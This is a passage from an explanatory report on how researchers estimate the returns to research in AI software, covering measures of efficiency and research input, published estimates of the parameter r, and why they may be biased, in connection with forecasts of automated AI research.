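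Part of the difference comes from what counts as performance. Developers now choose much of their training data to make models good at particular tasks, such as programming. That can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Models may also be getting better at the tests faster than they get better at real work. To look for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared how models did on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish and on benchmarks whose results they don't. Models did better on the first group by about two months' worth of progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

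Post-training also raises the newer estimates. It has produced large gains since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The text-prediction estimate includes none of those gains. Estimates that use benchmarks or time horizons include them, but may count too much of them as software progress. Post-training also uses computing power, and companies publish little about how much, so outsiders can mistake the effect of using far more computing power for better software.

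Comparing old and new models trained with the same compute gives a lower figure than 10-fold. Anson Ho describes one such pair, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. This is only one pair of models on one benchmark, but it suggests that 10-fold is closer to a high estimate than a middle one.

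Other estimates seem to agree on a lower rate, though they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists the eight-month halving time for text prediction beside a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. The last estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

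The least visible problem is that outsiders have to guess how much computing power went into training recent models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the compute figures for models since 2024 as uncertain. Suppose the true rate of progress is threefold a year, but researchers think the newest model used a third of its actual training compute. If they compare it with a model from two years earlier, they will estimate progress of 5.2-fold a year. If they compare it with a model from nine years earlier, the same mistake will raise the estimate only to 3.4-fold. Bad guesses therefore most distort estimates of recent progress, which matter most for predicting what automated research would do.

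## How is the research that goes into AI software counted?

Calculating r also requires the growth rate of research input. AI companies publish very little about how much research they do, so outsiders have to estimate this rate from staff numbers, spending and chip sales.

Only the growth rate of research effort matters for estimating r. If outsiders count half of a company's researchers every year, they will still get the growth rate right. Their estimate will be wrong if the part they miss grows faster or slower than the part they count. If it grows faster, the estimate of r will be too high.

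### Counting people

Researchers who publish papers are the easiest to count, because databases of papers cover whole fields and go back decades. But author counts are a poor guide to the research effort behind recent language models, since the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A company that hired hundreds of researchers and stopped publishing would appear to have shrunk. Author counts also treat someone who spent a week on a paper the same as someone who spent two years on it.

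Company headcount includes people who don't publish, but it also includes salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. Tadepalli cites growth in OpenAI's staff of 0.85 log units (about 2.3-fold) a year since late 2022, and a similar rate for AI laboratories in general. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* didn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they assumed that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. That may not hold for a company like OpenAI, which has built a large consumer business since it launched ChatGPT. If researchers fell from 70% of its staff to 35% over three years, their number would have grown 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold.

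The estimate of r also depends on whose staff we count. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. If efficiency triples every year, OpenAI's staff growth gives an r of 1.3 and the sector's gives 5.3. The same problem arose with computer chips, where counting only Intel roughly halved r. A company's software benefits from ideas found elsewhere, so one successful company's staff growth probably overstates the growth of the research behind its progress. But many people in the wider sector may do work that doesn't affect the best models. Neither count adjusts for differences in researchers' ability.

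### Counting computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI companies spend far more on this and other development work than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated the split at OpenAI in 2024 from spending figures obtained by journalists. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, and its accounts showed another $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the real research figure was $2 billion, for a total of about $5 billion.

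Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, for example, the run would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million, so around 90% of the $5 billion went to other work, such as experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of the year.

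*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because a single video model makes up about 40% of its estimated training costs, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

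These percentages are shares of spending. Research accounts for a smaller share of the calculations performed, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments often leave chips idle.

We can't tell from the size of these shares how fast experimental compute is growing. A news report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for four companies in every year from 2014, so the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate in their data.

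Cunningham and colleagues instead use the growth of the world's supply of AI chips, which they put at about 3.3-fold a year. This is a loose substitute, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. The figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

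The leading laboratories seem to be expanding faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. It puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include the cost of running models for customers, which may be growing faster than research spending.

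### Combining the two

A good measure of research input has to include both people and computing power, and so needs a weight for each. Cunningham and colleagues use each input's share of research spending:

growth rate of R = sum of (cost share × growth rate of each input)

The right weight for an input is its elasticity, the percentage by which total research input rises when the company has 1% more of that input. Outsiders can't observe elasticities, but each input's elasticity equals its share of research spending if the company gets as much research as possible for its money.

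To see why, suppose a company spends 65% of its research budget on compute and 35% on staff. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of staff, the company should move money from staff to compute until an extra dollar of either produced the same amount. At that point, 1% more compute costs 0.65% of the budget and 1% more staff costs 0.35%, so the research gains from each must be in the ratio 65 to 35. If 1% more of both inputs produces 1% more research, the separate gains are 0.65% and 0.35%. That last condition is only a choice of units, because the parallelism parameter, λ, accounts for any loss from duplicated work.

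Real companies may not spend their money so efficiently. For example, a laboratory that can't buy all the chips it wants would gain more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of staff, so compute's share of costs would understate its importance. Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares are still informative, because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth.

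Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose labour has a 35% share and grows 2.3-fold a year, or 0.83 log units, and compute has a 65% share and grows 3.3-fold, or 1.19 log units. Then

growth rate of R = 0.35 × 0.83 + 0.65 × 1.19 = 1.07

If efficiency triples every year, it grows by 1.10 log units a year, and r is 1.10 ÷ 1.07, or about 1.0. Counting only people as research input would give 1.10 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.3. The table shows how r varies with the measure of research input at this rate of efficiency growth.

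| Measure of research input | Growth per year | Log units per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 35% staff, 65% compute growing 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 35% staff, 65% compute growing 3.3-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| 35% staff, 65% compute growing fourfold | 3.3-fold | 1.19 | 0.9 |

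The 35% and 65% shares are close to the few real figures available. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Compute made up 75% of the total at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, and its share would be higher if the staff costs covered only researchers. Raising the compute share to 75% in the example would still give an r of about 1.0, because staff and compute grow at fairly similar rates. Tadepalli considers a version in which compute has a share of about two-thirds and grows 3.7-fold a year, so research input grows by 1.15 log units, or 3.2-fold, a year.

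In this example, the r of 1.0 applies when labour and computing power grow together. If the stock of computers were fixed, the progress from adding labour would depend on how well labour can replace experiments.

### Starting from total spending

Cunningham and colleagues also show that total research spending leads to the same index:

growth rate of R = growth rate of spending − growth rate of prices

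Prices are hard to measure because computing power gets cheaper quickly while salaries don't, and no existing price index covers this mixture. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company's research spending triples in a year while computing power gets 25% cheaper and salaries rise by 10%. With weights of 65% for computing power and 35% for salaries, the average price of research inputs falls by 14%, so research input grows 3.5-fold.

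Bloom and colleagues measured research on computer chips by dividing spending by salaries alone. In this example, that method would give growth of only 2.7-fold. If efficiency also tripled, r would be 1.1 with that method and 0.9 with the mixed price index, so the two results would fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A salary-only index is less suitable for AI than for older industries because so much AI research spending goes on computing power.

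### Counting research done by AI

AI agents now write much of the code for AI research, so a measure that counts only people and experiments is increasingly incomplete. One way to count the agents' labour is to measure the inference compute they use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any company's research spending goes on that compute.

At OpenAI, at least, the use of coding agents in research is growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every 27 days. In October, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending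 on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is probably still less than the researcher's pay.

A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the level, and the index depends heavily on it. If AI labour grew 100-fold (4.6 log units) in six months and averaged 1% of research spending over that time, it would have added 0.046 log units, or about 5%, to research input. If its share averaged 10%, it would have added 0.46 log units, or almost 60%. In the 10% case, with staff and experimental compute growing as in the earlier example, leaving out AI labour would hide about half of the growth in research input and make r look twice as high as it was. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calculation because its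 cost share is probably still low, though they note that its rapid growth implies a much faster rise in research input than before.

Computing power is also an imperfect unit for AI labour. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer models can also do more research with the same computing power, and an index based only on chips would leave out that improvement.

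### What companies could publish

AI companies could supply most of the missing numbers from their own records. Since the index requires only cost shares and growth rates, they wouldn't even have to reveal their total budgets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers
- spending on experimental compute over time, broken down by area of research
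- spending on inference compute over time
- total research spending each year, with a price index that the company constructs for its own inputs
- the training compute of recent models, which would improve estimates of efficiency growth

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments in which companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. These would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

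Anthropic has already collected some relevant information. Tadepalli describes how two Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, sorted the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks AI has taken over. Even the full list would not replace figures for spending on AI labour. Those spending figures would probably help most with estimating r from now on, because AI labour is the fastest-growing research input and the only one whose cost share is completely unknown.

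## What values of the returns parameter have been estimated?

Most published estimates of r use the balanced-growth formula, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, for example, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27.

Erdil and colleagues, whose 2024 survey supplied many of the values now in use, call this the naive method. It needs only two numbers, but it can mislead if growth wasn't steady. They therefore also fitted Jones's law to the data, using statistical models in which progress fluctuates at random around the path the law predicts. This made little difference for the US economy, where the fitted r was 0.25, but for computer chess it cut r to about a third.

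### Computer chess

Stockfish is the only piece of software for which Erdil and colleagues had frequent data on both research and progress. The project publishes estimates of how much each new version gains in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players, and of how many points the engine gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the second relationship to convert ratings into efficiency:

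efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient, because the older version would need about twice the computing time to play as well. This method gives 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. The measure of research input is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes to the code.

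Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting Jones's law instead gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two results differ because Stockfish wasn't on a balanced growth path. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Efficiency actually grew by about 55% a year, which in the fitted model can only be temporary. On average, growth in testing would have raised the pace of progress by about 9% a year (0.39 × 23) and growing difficulty would have lowered it by about 26% (0.48 × 55), so progress should have been slowing by roughly 17% a year. Simple division treats the average pace as one that could continue.

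Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it adopted neural networks. A model that allows only small random fluctuations can give biased estimates of λ and β when the data contain such a jump, so Erdil and colleagues chose one that allows occasional large gains.

An r of 0.83 is just over one standard error below 1, so the chess data are consistent with a true value above or below 1. Epoch AI still gives this estimate more weight than its others because the data are the best available. The estimate also measures efficiency by the computing power needed to run the program, which is the kind of efficiency that matters when AI systems do research. Its main weakness is that it measures research input by the number of tests and leaves out the work of the people who think of the changes. If developers got better at choosing what to test, research input grew faster than the number of tests, and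 the true r is lower than 0.83.

### Four fields with less data

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress over a period of years:

- Image recognition, where they measured progress by the computing power needed for training.
- Reinforcement learning, where they measured it by how much experience a system needs to learn a task.
- SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.
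- Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses.

They measured research input by the number of different authors who published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. This table's figures for author growth were calculated from their efficiency figures and the results of simple division.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | r by simple division | r after fitting (median) |
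|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 |

SAT solvers have by far the highest r, even though image recognition improved more than twice as fast, because r measures progress relative to growth in research effort. The number of authors working on image recognition almost doubled every year, while the number working on SAT solvers grew by only 9% a year.

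However, the figure for SAT solvers, the highest in the survey by Erdil and colleagues, has a weak basis. It comes from a paper that found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues assumed that algorithms had improved at the same rate as hardware, and for that rate they used the rule of thumb that hardware has a two-year doubling time.

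A single average growth rate isn't enough to determine λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% chance that it lay between 0.03 and 37.5. They then gave more weight to values that made the observed progress likely. The result is a compromise between the starting assumption and the data, which helps explain why the estimate for linear programming fell from 1.51 to 1.08.

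All four medians are above 1, but the 90% interval excludes 1 only for SAT solvers. The interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition and from 0.25 to 3.1 for linear programming.

### Adjusting the figures for automated research

Past returns may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI did the research on a fixed stock of computers. Eth and Davidson tried to correct for this in the earlier of Forethought's two papers. They started from the same estimates but gave most weight to the one for image recognition, because that field is closer to modern AI than the others. Epoch AI prefers the chess estimate for the quality of its data. The choice matters because one estimate is above the threshold and the other is below it.

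Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. They cite a study in which the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States rose 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees awarded each year rose 20- to 25-fold. These increases correspond to growth of about 7% a year, and dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of 4.

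Eth and Davidson urge particular caution with this figure, partly because progress varied enormously within the study. Almost half of the families hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If research grew by 7% a year in every family, r would be close to 0 for the first group and above 10 for the second.

Eth and Davidson then considered gains that the efficiency figures leave out. Better post-training and techniques that make a finished model run faster multiply the gains from better training methods, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might plausibly double it again. Their best guess for AI software was an r of about 1 to 4.

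That guess is for a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson lowered it to between about 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers. The true value would be near the bottom of that range if progress depends on large experiments, and near the top if improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts, can help a lot. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates lists the original range of 1 to 4, but the threshold applies to the lower range.

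In the later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden start from the value for image recognition and adjust it in five steps. The third and fifth factors in the table are calculated from the values they give before and after those steps.

| Step | Factor | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | – | 1.4 | Measured progress and author counts |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
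| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design methods for | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image recognition |
| Returns fall as software improves | × 0.7 | 1.2 | Judgement about the limits of software |

The two steps that use data also involve a lot of interpretation. The factor of two for capability depends on the earlier rough comparison between a better model and extra copies of a weaker one.

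The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition given earlier, 9 and 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to methods that became useful only as computing power grew, but the 9-month estimate is so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Finally, Davidson and Houlden use an estimate of r in the past to forecast its future value. They assume that software can become about ten billion times more efficient, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement until it reaches zero. They expect about three tenfold improvements by 2030, which would lower r from 1.7 to 1.2. In a version of their model that starts before full automation, they use a median of 1.7 instead.

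The result is close to the original 1.4 only because several large adjustments nearly cancel out. The median would fall to about 0.8, below the threshold, without the adjustment for post-training, or if fixed computing power for experiments halved r instead of reducing it by a quarter. Without the adjustment for larger computers, it would rise to 2.1.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. Within that range, they give equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, which they round to 60%. They also chose the width of the range by judgement, so the 60% isn't a measured probability.

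### Estimates for language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns parameter for language models using the same kind of Bayesian calculation as the 2024 survey, but counting papers instead of authors. Their central value was 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For image recognition it was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The lower end of the language-model interval is just above 1, though Ho and Whitfill consider the underlying data weak.

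These values have become influential. Chan, Winter and many co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use them as their main evidence that diminishing returns would not stop AI progress from accelerating (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

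The forecast is sensitive to small changes in r near the threshold. If λ is 1 and progress starts at the same pace, that pace takes about two and a half times as long to increase tenfold with an r of 1.07 as with an r of 1.2, and it never increases tenfold with an r of 0.95.

Estimates based on the staff of AI companies are lower than Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research staff to be growing about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 1. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log units a year by staff growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

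Unlike most of the earlier estimates, Tadepalli's relies mainly on the cost of running models. The preferred measure is the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, using open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this price falls 3.2-fold a year, or by 1.17 log units. Because the figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of progress in training. Dividing each of the four by the same staff growth shows how much the result depends on them:

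- The price of running open models gives an r of 1.36.
- The training compute needed for language models gives 1.15.
- The training compute needed for image recognition gives 1.07.
- Improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale give only 0.10.

The last figure excludes improvements that help more in larger training runs, and these improvements account for most of the measured progress. Whether to exclude them depends on how much they would help researchers who had no additional computing power.

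### Why the values differ

The table lists the estimates. The ranges are 90% intervals for the 2024 survey's four smaller fields and for Ho and Whitfill, and 95% intervals for chess and for Tadepalli. Tadepalli calculated the chess interval from the estimate's standard error. Forethought's ranges are judgements.

| Source | Field | Research input | Efficiency measured | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
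| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | Research spending divided by wages | Productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | Running | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | Running | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors | Training | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | Experience needed to learn | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
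| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | Running | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, growing hardware | Mainly researchers | Efficiency and capability | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed hardware | Mainly researchers | Efficiency and capability | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, fixed hardware | Research labour | Efficiency and capability | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
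| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | Training | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff | Training | 1.0 | – |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Staff at AI companies | Mostly running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from how fast each measure of research grew. If the efficiency of language models grows by 0.99 log units a year, the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for text prediction, then an r of 1.89 would mean that research grows about 1.7-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which would lower r to 1.15. So the choice between counting papers and counting staff accounts for most of the difference between Ho and Whitfill's estimate and Tadepalli's. Erdil and colleagues point out that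 a narrow measure of research often grows much faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base.

The estimates also differ in how much progress they attribute to researchers. Tadepalli counts only staff growth as research input, which attributes to staff progress that also required more computing power. If research input grew by 1.15 log units a year, as in the mixture of staff and computing power described earlier, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

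Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is the return to research labour when computing power for experiments stays fixed. In their model, labour and computing power contribute equally to research, so doubling both would produce 2.4 doublings of efficiency. Their 1.2 therefore has a different meaning from Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for image recognition, and the two values would have quite different implications for automated research despite being close.

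Most of the central values for AI lie between 1 and 2, but many of them rely on the same measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence that r is above 1 than it might seem. The nine-month doubling time for image recognition underlies the 2024 survey's estimate of 1.44, which Eth and Davidson weighted most heavily and Davidson and Houlden used as their starting point. The same doubling time is also one of the four figures that Tadepalli combined. Simple division would give an r for image recognition of about 0.5 instead of 1.45 if the true doubling time were 25 months, the upper end of its confidence interval, and about 3.3 if it were four months, the lower end.

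## How far can those estimates be trusted?

Even perfect records of past research and progress might not be enough to determine r, because more than one explanation can fit the same history. The records are also incomplete, and the gaps bias estimates of r upward in some cases and downward in others.

### Two trends, one ratio

Suppose research input and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year for a decade. Jones's law fits that history perfectly if λ and β are both 1, if both are 0.3, or if both are 0 and efficiency would have tripled every year whatever researchers did. But a sudden 900-fold increase in research input would make progress 900 times faster in the first case, about eight times faster in the second and no faster in the third.

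Smooth trends therefore determine only the ratio of λ to β, and only if we assume that research matters at all. To estimate λ and β separately, statisticians need research and efficiency to depart from their trends at different times. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information is left when they rarely do. If the logarithms of research and efficiency have a correlation of ρ, then

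effective number of observations = (1 − ρ²) × actual number

For the US economy ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. The fitted λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and the data can't rule out a λ of zero. The US value of r has a small standard error of 0.06 only if we assume that λ is positive. Without that assumption, the standard error is 17.4, because dividing by a β close to zero produces very large values.

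If something other than the measured research drove progress, the true return to that research is lower than the estimate, and possibly zero. In AI, experimental compute is an obvious candidate. Whitfill and colleagues use a version of Jones's law in which experimental compute is the only input, leaving out researchers. They chose it partly for simplicity, but also consider it plausible.

The chess data are more informative, because testing and efficiency didn't rise in step. Erdil and colleagues fitted two versions of the law to the first 80% of the Stockfish record, one in which research affects progress and one in which it doesn't. The first version gave the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that the second did. They call this evidence weaker than they would like.

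### What each method needs

The 2024 survey compares four ways of estimating r.

| Method | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple division | Divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research | Two average growth rates | Misleads if growth wasn't steady |
| Linear regression | Fits a straight-line relationship between logarithms | Frequent data, and efficiency that never stops rising | Only approximates Jones's law |
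| Maximum likelihood | Adds random fluctuations to the law and finds the values that make the data most probable | Plenty of data and a good model of the fluctuations | A different model of the fluctuations can change r |
| Bayesian inference | Starts from a prior assumption and adjusts it to the data | As little as one growth rate | Depends on the prior when data are scarce |

Regression works because taking logarithms turns Jones's law into a sum:

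log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log R

However, a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. Erdil and colleagues therefore used maximum likelihood for the US economy, as they did for chess. That method requires deciding whether each unit of research has its own luck or everyone working at the same time shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes their estimates of λ, β and r.

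The four software fields with only one average growth rate each have too little data for regression or maximum likelihood. Jones's law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so determining them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, even without random fluctuation. The prior has to make up for the missing data. Its median r of 1 was below the result of simple division in every field, so it pulled all four estimates down.

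The separate estimates of λ and β look implausible. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, ranging from 1.26 to 2.14, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Errors in λ and β could cancel out in their ratio, but a single data point isn't enough to check whether they do. The published intervals also assume that Jones's law is correct, so they understate the uncertainty.

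### Inputs that nobody counted

An estimate that leaves out one input gives the others credit for its effect. Suppose labour has a weight of s in research input and experimental compute has a weight of 1 − s, while g_L and g_E are their growth rates. Someone who counts only labour will get

measured r = r × [s + (1 − s) × g_E / g_L]

Estimates of r that count only staff as research input are too high when compute grows faster than staff. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 log units a year between 2022 and 2025, while its staff grew by 0.85. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds and assume efficiency grew by 1.1 log units a year. With these figures, r is 1.29 if only staff are counted and 0.96 if compute is included.

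The error is larger if we want to know what would happen with a fixed stock of computers. Only labour would then grow, and its return would be r × s, or 0.32, a quarter of the staff-only estimate. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their other estimates by dividing them by three, which puts them all below 1. The correction assumes that the weights would stay the same as compute became scarce relative to labour, and nobody knows whether they would.

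The same omission affects the debate about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added research capital, such as laboratories and computers, to the usual count of researchers. Between 1968 and 2019 the US stock of research capital grew by 3.4% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, and that researchers have lacked the capital to find them. But they mainly measure output by the number of new patent applications, not by percentage growth. As with corn yields counted in bushels, absolute gains can hold steady while percentage gains get harder.

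Ideas from outside are another uncounted input. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network. Language models depend on it, but it owes a lot to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses that work. Counting only one company's staff likewise makes r too low, because the company also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. But Ho and Whitfill note that outside ideas may be less useful to companies because nobody has shown that they work in very large models.

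Borrowed ideas can also make estimates of r too high. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Early on, each 1% gain in speed took about $200 worth of contributors' time, but after the first 19 or so records it took about $2,500. Most of the early records adapted known techniques, and these figures leave out the work of developing them. Someone who counted only the contributors' hours would have overestimated r at first, then concluded that returns had collapsed.

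### Cause, effect and timing

Companies decide how much research to do partly based on how much progress they expect. If a breakthrough attracts new researchers, research and progress will rise together even if the newcomers contribute little, which makes estimates of λ and r too high. If a company hires more people because progress is slowing, research will look less productive than it is.

AI agents provide a small-scale example. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs by AI coding agents and found that, with the agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher (a correlation of 0.55). But an agent whose search is going well may keep searching, so the result doesn't show that making other agents use more computing power would have improved their scores.

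Economists often deal with this problem by finding an "instrument", something that changes the amount of research but affects progress in no other way. A chip shortage that hit some laboratories but not others, for reasons unrelated to their work, might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for their chess data but didn't find a convincing one.

Simple division also underestimates r when research growth has recently sped up, because efficiency growth takes time to catch up. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and research growth suddenly rises from a long-standing 1.5-fold a year to threefold a year. Efficiency will still be growing 1.5-fold a year at first, so simple division will give an r of 0.37. It will give 0.64 after one year and 0.84 after two. Any delay between doing research and using the results would make the error last longer. Research at the leading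 AI companies has expanded quickly since 2022, so estimates that use their recent growth are probably too low.

Some estimates also combine figures from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency growth from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, but staff growth from 2022 to 2025. If software progress has sped up since 2023, this makes r too low. Replacing threefold efficiency growth a year with Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold would roughly double r if research growth stayed the same. But the error bars in the pretraining studies he reviews in his Epoch AI essay range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If research triples every year, those extremes give an r of 0.09 and 5.2.

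### A law outside its range

Economists designed Jones's law for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Forecasters now apply it to AI, where research might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The law puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't do that, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

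It is easy to write a law that includes such a limit:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ or m, whichever is smaller

Here m is the fastest possible pace of progress. If progress has always been slower than m, this law fits the past exactly as well as the original, with the same λ, β and r. But the two laws give different forecasts for automated research. If r is 2, progress keeps accelerating under the original law, while under the new one its pace rises to m and stays there. We can infer from past data only that m is higher than any pace yet observed. Ho and Whitfill describe a smoother version by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can add. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

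Cunningham and colleagues give another example, in which better algorithms stop improving AI systems once they outrun the available training compute. This limit would also have gone unnoticed while training compute was growing quickly. In both examples, acceleration could stop soon after automation even if r was above 1 in the historical data.

### Ho and Whitfill's experiments

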